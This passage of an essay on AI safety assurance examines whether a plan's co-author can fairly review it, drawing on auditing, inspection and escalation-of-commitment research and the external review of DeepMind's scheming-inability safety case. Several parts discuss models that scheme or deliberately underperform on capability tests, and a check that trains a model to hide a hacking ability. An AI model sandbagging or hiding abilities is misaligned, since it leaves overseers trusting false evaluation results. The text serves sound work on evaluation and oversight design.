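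If 40 flaws remain after the first review and the co-author also does the second, missing 90% of them again, 36 survive. If an independent newcomer does the second review instead and misses 40%, 16 survive. If the newcomer has read the co-author's favourable report and misses 60% because of it, 24 survive.

| Who takes the second look | Chance of missing what the first look missed | Flaws left out of 100 |
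|---|---|---|
| The co-author | 90% | 36 |
| A newcomer swayed by the co-author's report | 60% | 24 |
| The co-author and a swayed newcomer | 54% | 21.6 |
| An independent newcomer | 40% | 16 |
| The co-author and an independent newcomer | 36% | 14.4 |

On these figures, an independent newcomer working alone does better than a co-author paired with a swayed newcomer. Keeping the co-author as a second reviewer catches fewer than two more flaws in 100, so the case for keeping them has to rest on what they know.

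The last row assumes that one reviewer's objection is enough to prompt action. If both reviewers must agree, only about two of the newcomer's 24 discoveries count, because the co-author doesn't recognise the others. Nearly 38 flaws would then survive, more than if the co-author worked alone. In practice the newcomer would persuade the co-author of some of the others, but a committed co-author is hard to persuade. A board that appoints two reviewers therefore needs to decide beforehand what happens when they disagree.

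Nobody has measured these rates for safety reviewers, and the figure for the independent newcomer is probably too optimistic, because some flaws are hard for everyone to see. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of the easy flaws and 70% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. The average miss rate is still 40%, but two reviewers who never speak to each other would both miss 25 flaws in 100, not the 16 you get by multiplying the averages. A newcomer can therefore miss the same flaws as the co-author without having been influenced by the co-author.

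A newcomer can also be much less skilled than the co-author and still be useful. If the co-author missed 40 flaws, a newcomer who misses three-quarters of them would leave 30, compared with 36 if the co-author looks again.

However, less knowledgeable reviewers will raise more mistaken objections. Suppose 20 plans in 100 have a serious flaw, and the co-author has missed eight of them. A newcomer with the usual 40% miss rate finds about five of those eight. If the newcomer also wrongly objects to one in five of the 80 sound plans, the board receives about 21 objections, 16 of them mistaken. The co-author can help remove the mistaken ones once the newcomer has written down the objections.

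### Inspectors who return

Inspectors visit the same places repeatedly and count what they find, so we can see what changes when a new inspector takes over. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida. After allowing for some inspectors being stricter than others, they found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention on their first visit to a restaurant than on later ones.

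Restaurant inspectors don't design the kitchens they inspect, so reviewer commitment doesn't explain this result. But a co-author reading a plan for the fifth time may skim it for the same reason, even if they feel no need to defend it. The result also suggests that a newcomer's advantage wears off quickly, so a fresh reviewer who stays for the next three versions of a plan will probably read the last one less carefully than the first, even without having written any of it.

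Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, found a smaller difference among auditors who check working conditions in factories that supply international brands. One large auditing company gave them data on 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, from 2004 to 2009. When at least one member of the audit team had audited the factory before, the team reported 4% fewer violations, or 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5.

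Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and allowed for the tendency of successive audits to find fewer violations. The company told them that it chose auditors mainly for their languages and availability, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to the factories that had improved most. The violations were fairly clear-cut, such as a locked exit or inadequate first-aid supplies. Judging whether a test resembles a real attack is much more subjective, so familiarity could have more effect there, but the factory data can't show this.

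Who paid for the audit and how much training the auditors had mattered at least as much as familiarity. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken, so about two courses would offset the effect of a returning auditor, if the training caused the difference. An organisation that can make only one reform might do better to train its reviewers, or change who pays them, than to replace them.

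It is also unclear how much a newcomer helps when a returning auditor is still on the team. Short and colleagues found much the same result when they looked only at teams of two or more, but they counted a team as returning if even one member had been there before. They did not separate mixed teams from teams in which everybody had returned.

Short and colleagues also could not identify why returning auditors reported less. Friendship with the factory's managers, boredom and better knowledge of the factory are all possible explanations. If a returning auditor knows that an apparent violation is harmless, the shorter report may be more accurate. The researchers still advise brands to rotate their auditors regularly, and the small effect doesn't make that bad advice where rotation is cheap.

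### How long auditors have to wait

Financial auditors have rules against reviewing work they recently led. Before an audit firm issues its report on a company's accounts, a senior person who did not work on the audit reviews the team's most important judgements. Under ISQM 2, the international standard for these reviews, a partner who has led a company's audit must wait at least two years before becoming its reviewer. AS 1220, the equivalent standard for audits of US public companies, also excludes anyone who led either of the two previous audits, though it exempts some small firms.

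The standards also address the risk that a reviewer gradually becomes part of the team. AS 1220 says reviewers should not make decisions for the audit team. ISQM 2 requires firms to decide at what point discussions between the team and the reviewer threaten the reviewer's objectivity, and what to do about it. An assessor who answers a developer's questions about a threshold every week for two months could similarly become a co-author of the plan without writing any of it.

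Even with a waiting period, someone can review the same company's audit year after year and have earlier verdicts to be consistent with, much as METR does with Anthropic's risk reports. *The impact of continuity on concurring partner reviews* (Favere-Marchesi and Emby, 2005) examines this problem ("concurring partner" is an older name for the reviewer). American rules address it by requiring both the lead partner and the reviewing partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years.

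Waiting may weaken people's attachment to their past decisions. Research has found that when executives join the board that supervises their old company, the company becomes less likely to write down the value of its past acquisitions. This effect is weaker when the executive has waited longer before joining. But an executive who waits three years also loses touch with former colleagues, so the effect could be weaker because the executive feels less loyal to them.

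A two-year restriction suits audits, which happen annually, better than assurance plans, because a frontier developer may write several plans in that time and keep the same paragraph about prompting in all of them. It would make more sense to tie the restriction to the text, so that nobody judges a provision they helped write while it remains in use.

Some rules require rotating whole organisations. Short and colleagues mention California's greenhouse gas regulations, which require companies to change their emissions verification firm every six years. Changing firms also removes the previous verifier's colleagues, who might be reluctant to contradict a coworker. But this requires many verifiers to choose from, and very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

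### When a newcomer decides no better

Several management researchers have recommended changing the decision maker partway through a troubled project. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested this advice on 123 employees of an international engineering firm. They used an imaginary scenario that the firm's managers had helped to write and that was familiar to the participants.

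The firm had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. It had spent $60,000, and the client now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Participants could stop and accept the loss of $60,000, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything. Since carrying on meant an average loss of $80,000, stopping was the better choice.

Barton and colleagues told half the participants that they had authorised the money themselves, and the other half that a predecessor had. They also gave some participants feedback that the original decision had shown good judgement, and others feedback that it had shown poor judgement and could be viewed as a disaster.

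| | Continued after reading that the judgement was good | Continued after reading that it was poor |
|---|---|---|
| Had made the original decision | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Had inherited it | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, half the people who had made the decision carried on, compared with 45% of those who had inherited it, so replacing the decision maker would have changed very little on average. Feedback made a significant difference only to people who had made the decision themselves. People who had inherited it did much better than decision makers who had been reassured, but somewhat worse than those who had been criticised.

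Barton and colleagues concluded that a firm may do better to keep the original decision makers and present disappointing results to them in a negative light. That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. They described the options as money saved to people who had received praise and as money lost to people who had received criticism, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the wording. In a real organisation, people who expect blame may also hide bad results, which nobody in this scenario could do.

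The reassured group's result is still worrying. When an assurance plan runs into trouble, kind colleagues will tell its co-author that it was sensible at the time, and the people in this experiment who heard something similar were the most likely to carry on. Bringing in a new reviewer may not solve the problem either, since nearly half of the newcomers chose to continue somebody else's losing project.

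Newcomers can even take on the original decision maker's commitment. Loh, Coyte and Cheng report in *Is a fresh pair of eyes always better?* that Gunia and colleagues found in 2009 that people who had no part in a decision may escalate their commitment to it if they feel a strong psychological connection to whoever made it. Letting a co-author of the plan choose the new reviewer would be unwise, because they might well choose a friend or a former student.

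### Getting a newcomer to speak up

A fresh reviewer who sees a flaw still has to report it. In Loh and colleagues' experiment, participants played consultants reviewing a failing project, which its manager had decided to continue despite many bad signs. Some played internal consultants, who worked for the same company, and others played consultants from an outside firm. Neither group had helped start or run the project.

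Top management asked some of the consultants only to check whether the project had followed the company's procedures, and asked the others to report any concerns as well. Internal consultants who were also asked to report concerns were less likely to disagree with the manager and less willing to take their concerns to top management. Loh and colleagues think the request made them feel a conflict between the job and their loyalty to a colleague. The request made no difference to how willing the outside consultants were to speak up.

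This was role-play, and people may behave differently when a real colleague's project is at stake. But the result is a problem for having one employee review another's work. An employee who has never seen the assurance plan may count as a fresh reviewer but still hesitate to tell the board that the plan was never good enough, and explicitly inviting them to say so might make them more hesitant. METR's staff at Anthropic are outsiders with company laptops and desks, and it is hard to say which group of consultants they would resemble after a year.

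The wording of the task can also affect what outsiders notice. Loh and colleagues describe work by Kadous and Sedor (2004) in which outside consultants recommended abandoning a failing project only if asked to judge whether it should continue. Consultants given a different task took in less of the relevant information. The two experiments are compatible, because one is about noticing a problem and the other is about reporting it. A fresh reviewer who is asked whether the developer followed the plan may never consider whether the plan was sufficient, so the instructions should explicitly include that question.

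#### Avoiding the review

People may also try to keep a new reviewer from being brought in. McNamara and colleagues reported in 2002 that bankers avoided downgrading loans to keep from triggering intervention. Any rule that brings in a new reviewer when the existing one reports a serious problem gives reviewers the same incentive. A co-author who knows that writing "possibly inadequate" will lead to their replacement can write "needs further work" instead.

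The simplest answer is to schedule the fresh review in advance, for every plan or a random sample, so it doesn't depend on what the co-author says. A board could also let outsiders trigger it, such as the person in the invented example who raised the model's score from 12% to 31% and had no reason to keep quiet.

Separating the two roles can also affect the start of a project. Loh and colleagues cite an accounting experiment by Brüggen and Luft (2016), in which initial costs could be understated more when different people decided on the initial investment and on later funding. A developer might similarly promise less thorough testing, or describe the testing more vaguely, if it expected the final reviewer to know nothing about the negotiations. A written record of the developer's promises would give the new reviewer some protection.

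### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Frontier AI has at least one detailed example of a review by people who had no part in the work. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues published their criticisms of that argument in April 2026, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

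DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers worked from published documents. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total.

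Each team member first read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts. The team's combined notes already covered many of the concerns in the final report, though no one member's notes did. Members with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance noticed more. Some members had never worked on a safety case before.

#### What the outsiders found

Several of the problems were terms that DeepMind had left undefined in the safety case. It was unclear what counted as severe harm, and whether the "model" included the tools and software around it. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and use across Google would create many more ways for something to go wrong.

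A co-author who remembered what "internal deployment" was meant to cover might not notice that the text never says so.

The reviewers also disputed the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight could not either unless it was extremely good at hiding. Barrett and colleagues answered with two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

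These examples are good, but they prove less than they seem to, because DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm. The reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss falls well short of it. In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as something that significantly harms humanity, and by that standard the CrowdStrike failure might not count either. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what severe harm means, and DeepMind could have settled that part by defining the term in the safety case.

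Barrett and colleagues then judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in actual use. DeepMind had also not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, and a model that deliberately underperformed would produce the same reassuring scores.

#### How much credit goes to freshness

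Nobody gave the same task to people who had helped write the safety case, so this review can't show how many of the problems insiders would have missed. DeepMind had itself listed some possible defeaters, and one of the reviewers' main counterarguments built on them. Barrett and colleagues also praised the safety case as unusually explicit, which made its weaknesses easier to find.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends. This is a reasonable way to counter an author's optimism, but reviewers who look for faults will report more of them, fairly or not. They also judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision, though they acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or only for research. A few of their complaints would be unfair if it was only a research paper.

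A reviewer who did not write the plan may still be committed to a particular method. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the framework the team used to judge the safety case, and several of the criticisms are that DeepMind's argument did not follow the rules of a related notation. This doesn't make the criticisms wrong, but a board that wants a balanced verdict should look for newcomers with different training.

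### Lost knowledge, scarce experts and delay

Barrett and colleagues' distance from DeepMind made their review more work. They built their own account of how the model might cause harm and how serious the consequences would be, partly because DeepMind had published no such analysis. They say that if they had been in close contact with the company, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing documents before spending more time on it. A co-author could probably have quickly explained what "internal deployment" meant.

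Some of that work was worth doing anyway. Barrett and colleagues think that reviewers understand a system better, and are less open to influence, if they first work out for themselves how it could cause harm. They advise reviewers to decide which parts of a safety case are weakest before reading the developer's own assessment. They also recommend that team members form their own judgements before discussing them.

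A new reviewer can follow this advice and still get the facts they need. The developer can answer factual questions at the start, such as who will use the model and which tools it will have. The co-author's reasons for thinking the tests sufficient can wait until the new reviewer has written a first verdict. The reviewer may then revise that verdict, and readers can compare the two versions to see what the co-author's explanation changed. Separating facts from opinions won't always be this easy, because a drafter's description of a test often includes a defence of it.

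Keeping the same reviewer has advantages that a written handover may not preserve. Loh and colleagues cite research by Boulding and others (2017) which found that keeping the same decision maker helped when a company used real-option analysis, which values the ability to expand, delay or abandon a project later. Similarly, a reviewer who has watched a testing programme develop may know which early result was a fluke. Managers of factory auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same auditors back to a factory could make an audit quicker and cheaper, because the auditors already knew the place and the staff.

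The shortage of experts is harder to solve in AI than in factory auditing. A field with only two people who understand a kind of test can still separate the roles by having one advise on plans and the other judge them. Rotating reviewers takes many more people, because someone new has to come in every few rounds.

New reviewers also lose their independence from the plan when they suggest remedies, because they have then helped write it. They could instead describe a gap and leave the developer to fill it, but the developer may then need three attempts to find a remedy the reviewer could have suggested on the first day. When the capability is dangerous and release is imminent, it may be better to accept the suggestion and find someone else for the next round.

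Developers' most likely objection is delay. Six people working full time could in principle do in under three weeks what took Barrett's team three months, if the work could be divided neatly among them. That schedule would allow only one round of criticism, with no time for the developer to reply or for the reviewers to check its changes. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster review is possible.

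Much of the work doesn't have to wait for the results, however. In the invented example, anyone could have seen on the day of signing that the plan did not require testers to keep looking for better prompts. A newcomer could examine the plan while the developer prepares and runs the tests, and give the board a written opinion on whether it is sufficient before anyone knows the results. Only judging the results would then be left to do before release. If the developer rewrites the plan in response, it loses less time than if it had discovered the same gap after the tests.

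If no other expert is available, a board could appoint a capable person from a neighbouring field, such as a security engineer to review a plan for biological tests. This reviewer would need the co-author's help to rule out mistaken objections, but could still find more of the missed flaws than the co-author would on a second look.

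## Safeguards when the same reviewer stays

A board may keep a plan's co-author as its reviewer because nobody else is qualified or because a newcomer would take too long to learn the system. The board can still limit what the co-author does before signing and change how they handle the results. Most of these safeguards cost less than a second reviewer, but several depend on the co-author's honesty or imagination.

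### Raising objections without drafting

Peter Froome and Robin Bloomfield helped create the role of independent assessor for British defence projects in a 1991 standard. In *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, Froome (2005) describes what he calls a classic problem, in which an assessor finds part of the safety documentation unsatisfactory and the contractor asks the assessor to revise it. Froome thinks the assessor should refuse, because anyone who rewrites the text takes ownership of part of the argument. The assessor can instead point to a published standard or to a similar project that did it well.

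The ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011) also advises assessors not to help write the safety case. It quotes guidelines for defence projects, which warn that assessors who give in-depth advice "then have an interest in the success of the advice". The guidelines recommend that the assessor identify weaknesses and missing evidence, and that a separate safety consultant advise on what to do about them.

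Assessors can still give advice, but the ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) limits it to what they would tell any broadly similar project. They can describe good practice, interpret a standard or explain the consequences of choosing a technology, but they shouldn't say which design to choose or how to deal with a particular hazard. By this test, a reviewer of an AI evaluation plan could tell a developer that testers should keep improving their prompts until the gains stop, but shouldn't propose a limit of 20% for a particular set of tasks.

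Assessors must also justify their independence in writing and report any change to it. Clients may comment on the assessor's reports but, according to the ISA Working Group's planning guidance, may not veto them or require changes.

These rules come from professional experience, not experiments. Their best experimental support is probably Gramling and colleagues' finding that internal auditors were lenient only about deficiencies directly related to their own advice. A reviewer who has given no specific advice therefore has fewer deficiencies to be lenient about.

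Staying out of the drafting is harder than the rules suggest. Froome accepts that an assessor who calls something unacceptable should say why, and a clear explanation often tells the developer exactly what to write. He also lets assessors give general advice on whether a proposed argument would be acceptable, which comes close to approving it early. He notes that standards that set goals but leave the methods open need more interpretation, so developers ask for more advice. Frontier AI has few settled methods and few broadly similar projects, so reviewers have little general advice to give.

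Even a reviewer who follows the rules may feel bound by their approval of the final text. Limiting the reviewer's role makes it easier to admit a flaw, but it doesn't help anyone notice one.

### Fixing a failing result in advance

Managers often keep selling a new product after its launch has clearly failed. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) confirmed this tendency in controlled experiments with senior executives, then tested five possible ways to reduce it.

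The two most effective aids were committing the executives to a predetermined decision rule and bringing in a new decision maker to decide whether to stop or continue. The new decision maker worked slightly better than the rule. Giving the executives better information didn't help much, and neither did asking them to commit to a decision rule of their own at launch. No aid removed the tendency completely.

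An assurance plan's threshold may be more like the rules the executives set for themselves than like a predetermined rule, because the reviewer helped negotiate it. People may choose a lenient rule for themselves, or feel entitled to reinterpret a rule they wrote. If either explains the result, a limit that a regulator sets for all developers would constrain the reviewer better than one negotiated for a single plan. But a common limit may not suit every test, since a score of 20% on one set of tasks could be as alarming as 50% on another.

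A limit also works only if the plan says how to calculate the score. Suppose five of the 40 tasks in the invented plan crash, and the model averages 18% on the other 35. The model passes if the testers ignore the crashed tasks, but if it would have solved all five, its average over all 40 would have been about 28%. A reviewer who wants the plan to succeed could choose the more favorable calculation after seeing the results and sincerely believe it was the natural choice.

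The more serious problem is that a threshold cannot catch a flaw in the plan itself. Committing firmly to the 20% limit would only have made the invented plan's 12% score look more authoritative.

A plan can state in advance what result would mean the test has failed, as well as what result would mean the model has failed. Testers could take a model with a known hacking ability, train it to hide that ability under ordinary prompting, and see whether the agreed procedure brings it out. If it doesn't, the procedure has failed, whatever the new model scores. This would be a useful check on a reviewer who helped write the plan, because a bad result would count against the plan before anyone had to criticise it. The check could still give false comfort if the ability hidden for the test were easier to bring out than one hidden in a real case.

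### Agreeing when to reopen the plan

The US Food and Drug Administration's special protocol assessment, its formal approval of a trial design, comes with written conditions for going back on it. A company sends FDA the trial protocol with specific questions, and FDA aims to answer within 45 days. If they agree in writing on the trial's design and size, US law allows changes after the trial has begun in only two situations. Either the company consents in writing, or the director of the reviewing division decides that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness, has emerged since testing began. The director must put that decision in writing and offer the company a meeting about the issue. The agreement doesn't guarantee that FDA will approve the drug.

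The exception depends on when the issue was identified, not when it arose, so it can cover a flaw that was there from the start but went unnoticed. This makes it easier for reviewers to act, since they don't have to admit a mistake. It also lets them describe a poor original judgement as new science. A reopening clause for AI should require the reviewer to record whether the plan was inadequate when signed or became inadequate later.

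#### The Vascepa agreement

FDA withdrew one of these agreements in 2013. The drug company Amarin sold Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid, for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. It wanted to sell the drug to the much larger group of people who were already taking statins but still had high triglycerides. FDA had agreed to a trial, ANCHOR, that measured whether Vascepa lowered triglycerides in these patients, and the trial found that it did.

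After ANCHOR began, however, large trials of other drugs that alter blood fats found that adding them to statins didn't clearly prevent heart attacks and strokes. This cast doubt on whether lower triglycerides were a good sign of benefit. In October 2013 a panel of outside experts voted 9 to 2 against the wider use. FDA withdrew the agreement about two weeks later, saying that a substantial scientific issue had emerged. Amarin appealed and lost.

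In 2018 REDUCE-IT, a larger Amarin trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events directly, found about 25% fewer of them among people taking Vascepa. FDA approved a wider use the next year, although some researchers think the mineral oil in the trial's placebo made the drug look better than it was. The later result doesn't show that FDA was wrong in 2013, because a drug can work even if an earlier trial measured the wrong thing to prove it. Similarly, a model may be harmless even if its evaluation plan was too weak to show that.

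The case proves that a regulator can abandon a design it approved, but several large trials and a lopsided vote by outsiders gave this regulator unusually good reasons to do so. The case is weak evidence of what a reviewer with only a doubt would do. The statute also leaves the decision to the division that reviewed the design, so the people with the most reason to defend the design may have to start the process. An AI developer's plan could instead list events that automatically reopen it, such as anyone exceeding the agreed limit on the same tasks with a method the plan didn't require.

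#### Keeping a promise

A reviewer may refuse to reopen a plan for reasons other than bias. The developer may have spent six months and a lot of money on tests because the reviewer agreed they would be enough, and people should generally keep promises that others have relied on. But the reviewer owes this duty to the developer. It doesn't make weak evidence stronger, and the public, who would bear the risk, never agreed that the tests would be enough.

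The reviewer should therefore judge whether the plan supports the claim and, if it doesn't, decide separately what the developer is owed for having relied on it. Fair compensation might be a quick review of the extra tests, a public statement that the developer kept to the agreement, or a share of the costs. If the flaw is minor, the reviewer could reasonably let the agreement stand until the next version and say so openly.

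A board can look for bias by asking the reviewer to judge the plan as if the developer hadn't yet spent anything on it. If the reviewer would then call the plan inadequate, they have been honouring a promise and can explain that. If they still call it adequate, the board can ask another expert to check that claim about the evidence.

### Answering for the reasoning

A board that judges reviewers by what happens after release gives them a reason to defend their plans and learns very little. Suppose one inadequate plan in 100 leads to visible harm. A reviewer who approved 20 inadequate plans would still have about an 82% chance of a clean record. The board could instead judge reviewers on what evidence they considered, which objections they took seriously and why they rejected the rest.

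In a laboratory experiment published in 1992, people put less money into a losing choice when they expected others to evaluate how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. Setting minimum targets in advance also helped. Boulding and colleagues got less encouraging results with such rules when executives wrote their own. The benefit of judging the process is uncertain, though, because of the failed replication mentioned earlier.

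Timing may be part of the difficulty. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research and concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know the audience's views. The audience must be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how people reason, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People who have already committed themselves to a view tend to look for better ways to defend it.

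A co-author who first hears about the hearing when the results arrive is in that position. The board would have to announce the hearing before the first draft and again when the plan is ready to sign. The developer would also be a poor audience, since everyone knows which verdict it wants. Froome sensibly adds that a searching assessment should improve an assessor's career prospects, not damage them.

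The reviewer needs to write something that others can examine. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends that evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement" that sets out their understanding of the system and its problems, their opinion of the safety case, and their decision on deployment. The ISA Working Group requires assessors to distinguish fact and evidence from opinion and judgement.

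Its code also advises them to avoid subjective findings because these are hard to defend. That is reasonable where detailed standards exist, but it could discourage an AI reviewer from reporting an important doubt. For example, nobody can prove that 40 practice tasks are too unlike real attacks. A reviewer should be able to report such a doubt if the report labels it as unproven.

A reviewer can give good written reasons for a wrong conclusion. A committed reviewer may document every step thoroughly, and someone who checks the document only for completeness will rate it highly. The board therefore has to ask an informed person to read and challenge the reasoning, which takes up some of the time it saved by not appointing a second reviewer.

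### Making the opposite case

Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to reduce their bias much. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston ran a new version of the death-penalty experiment described earlier, in which students rated a study more highly when they liked its result. They told some students to be as objective as possible, and those students remained biased. They told others to ask themselves, as they judged each study, whether they would have given the same rating if it had produced the opposite result. This largely removed the bias.

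The question needs some adapting for reviews of AI. Suppose the reviewer of the invented plan asks, "Would I have trusted this test if the model had scored 31% instead of 12%?" The answer is yes, because solving the tasks shows that the model can do them. The same test is much weaker evidence when the score is low, because a model can fail tasks it is able to solve. A better question is, "If this model could really score 31%, how might it still have scored 12% here?" One of the more obvious answers is that the search for prompts was inadequate.

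The original question becomes useful once somebody has raised an objection. If the reviewer wants to dismiss the new prompting method because ordinary users won't discover it, the question is whether the reviewer would have said that if the method had lowered the score to 8%.

#### Defeaters in use

Engineers also write counterarguments, called defeaters, into the safety argument. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. Assurance cases include safety cases and similar arguments about security or reliability.

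| Method | People who had used it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Peer or independent review | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Checking each step of the argument in turn | 5 |

One of the 19 worried that engineers rely too much on peer review. Another described using defeaters for the first time on a product that already had several safety cases, one for each release. The team found about 25 problems it hadn't seen before, and around 12 of them were hard to fix. This is encouraging for a board that has to keep a reviewer who helped write the plan, because people who had repeatedly missed problems found them when they changed their method. But nobody compared defeaters with another careful reading of the same length, so the extra attention may explain some of the findings.

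Diemert and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks, which may have favoured practitioners who like these methods. The interviews show which methods some experienced people use but don't measure how well they work. Thirteen of the 19 interviewees named extra work as a barrier to checking their confidence in a case, and one imagined a manager complaining that looking into it would delay the project.

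The practitioners also had trouble knowing when to stop, since it is always possible to think of another doubt. Under Assurance 2.0, developers and evaluators should continue until they are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby know that some doubts will remain, and they want people to accept these consciously and record them in the case. But the reviewer still has to decide which doubts are credible, so a committed reviewer could stop too early and believe they had followed the rule.

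Counting resolved defeaters, the identified doubts that engineers have answered, wouldn't solve this. Some engineers keep such a count, but resolving 25 out of 25 is not obviously better than resolving 3 out of 3. The 25 may be trivial, and engineers can often reword an ordinary claim as a doubt and then answer it. Practitioners also disagree about whether to leave resolved defeaters in the final document, because readers who don't know the method may mistake them for unresolved criticisms.

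#### A separate argument

A stronger version puts the argument against the system in its own document. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) compares a safety case with a court hearing at which only one side speaks. It suggests writing an "unsafe case", which argues that the system isn't acceptable, or a single case that makes both arguments with proportionate effort. The working group doesn't go as far as Leveson, who proposes trying only to show that a system is unsafe, because this could replace one bias with another.

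A reviewer can also write an independent argument for safety and compare it with the developer's. Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, tried this on a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. With help from an expert assessor, they began with a claim that an assessor would want to check. The claim was that the shutdown system's own design would not make it miss a necessary shutdown after any credible failure in the systems that send it signals. They expected a developer's safety case not to be organised around this claim. Working through it makes the assessor ask whether evidence scattered across the developer's case fits together.

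They divided the possible failures into single random ones, such as a broken valve, and systematic ones that affect several parts at once, such as a design error. They added a third branch for everything else because the regulator's list of failures was incomplete.

Gao and colleagues' advice on claims of completeness applies directly to AI evaluation. If a developer claims to have found all the hazards, they want to see a method likely to find them, a qualified team, and a serious effort to find more that turned up nothing. For a claim that a model can't do something, the equivalent of that last effort would be a serious search for better prompts that didn't raise the score. A reviewer who included this search in an independent argument would notice that the developer's plan has no result for it.

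Gao and colleagues didn't test whether assessors who write their own arguments catch more flaws. A reviewer may also become committed to their own argument and judge the developer's by how closely it matches. In the longer term, Gao and colleagues hope for templates that both developers and assessors accept, which would make reviews faster but might give both sides the same blind spots.

#### Assigned and sincere dissent

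The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also encourages people to play devil's advocate in meetings, and to ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?". Changing the question takes no extra work, but experiments suggest that a devil's advocate is less effective than somebody who really disagrees.

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups produced more and better solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when a member had been told to disagree. In an experiment with managers and other employees, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real disagreement did more than an assigned devil's advocate to stop groups favouring information that supported their first choice. Perhaps hearing someone argue an assigned objection makes people feel that they have dealt with it.

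A co-author assigned to argue against the plan has an interest in losing the argument. It's still worth asking for one, because even a half-hearted argument may reveal a missing test, but a board would be wise to give it less weight than objections from someone who believes the plan is inadequate. If a team member argued unsuccessfully for a stricter test during drafting, that person could write the opposing case with conviction, without the delay of bringing in a newcomer.

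### Which safeguards would have caught the prompting gap

The invented plan didn't require testers to keep looking for better prompts. The safeguards would have affected its reviewer at different times.

| Safeguard | What it would have done | Would it have exposed the gap before the 31% score? |
|---|---|---|
| No drafting by the reviewer | Left the reviewer freer to criticise the plan | Only if the reviewer thought of it |
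| The 20% limit | Passed the model at 12% | No |
| A failing result for the test itself | Shown whether the agreed prompting could bring out a hidden ability | Quite possibly |
| Grounds for reopening | Forced a written decision once someone exceeded the limit | No |
| Accountability for reasoning | Made the reviewer explain why 12% reflected the model's full ability | Probably, if the reader was well informed |
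| Considering the opposite | Made the reviewer ask how a capable model could have scored 12% | Probably |
| Recorded defeaters | Prompted someone to write that a better prompt might raise the score | Probably |
| The reviewer's own argument | Called for evidence that a search for better prompts had found none | Probably, if written early |

These are judgements about an imaginary plan, not measured success rates. The gap is also fairly easy to find, because a reviewer who looked for defeaters would see it in the literature on inability arguments. "Probably" would be too optimistic in every row for a danger that nobody has described yet.

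Safeguards that require the reviewer to explain what the low score means seem most likely to expose the gap. Rules for the score do little until somebody else discovers the problem. The reopening clause would then be valuable, because the reviewer couldn't quietly decide that 31% didn't matter. A board with little money could reasonably combine that clause with a short written argument from the reviewer about what evidence a claim of inability would need.

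The reviewer would have to write their own argument before reading the developer's draft, because the draft would influence any argument they wrote afterward.
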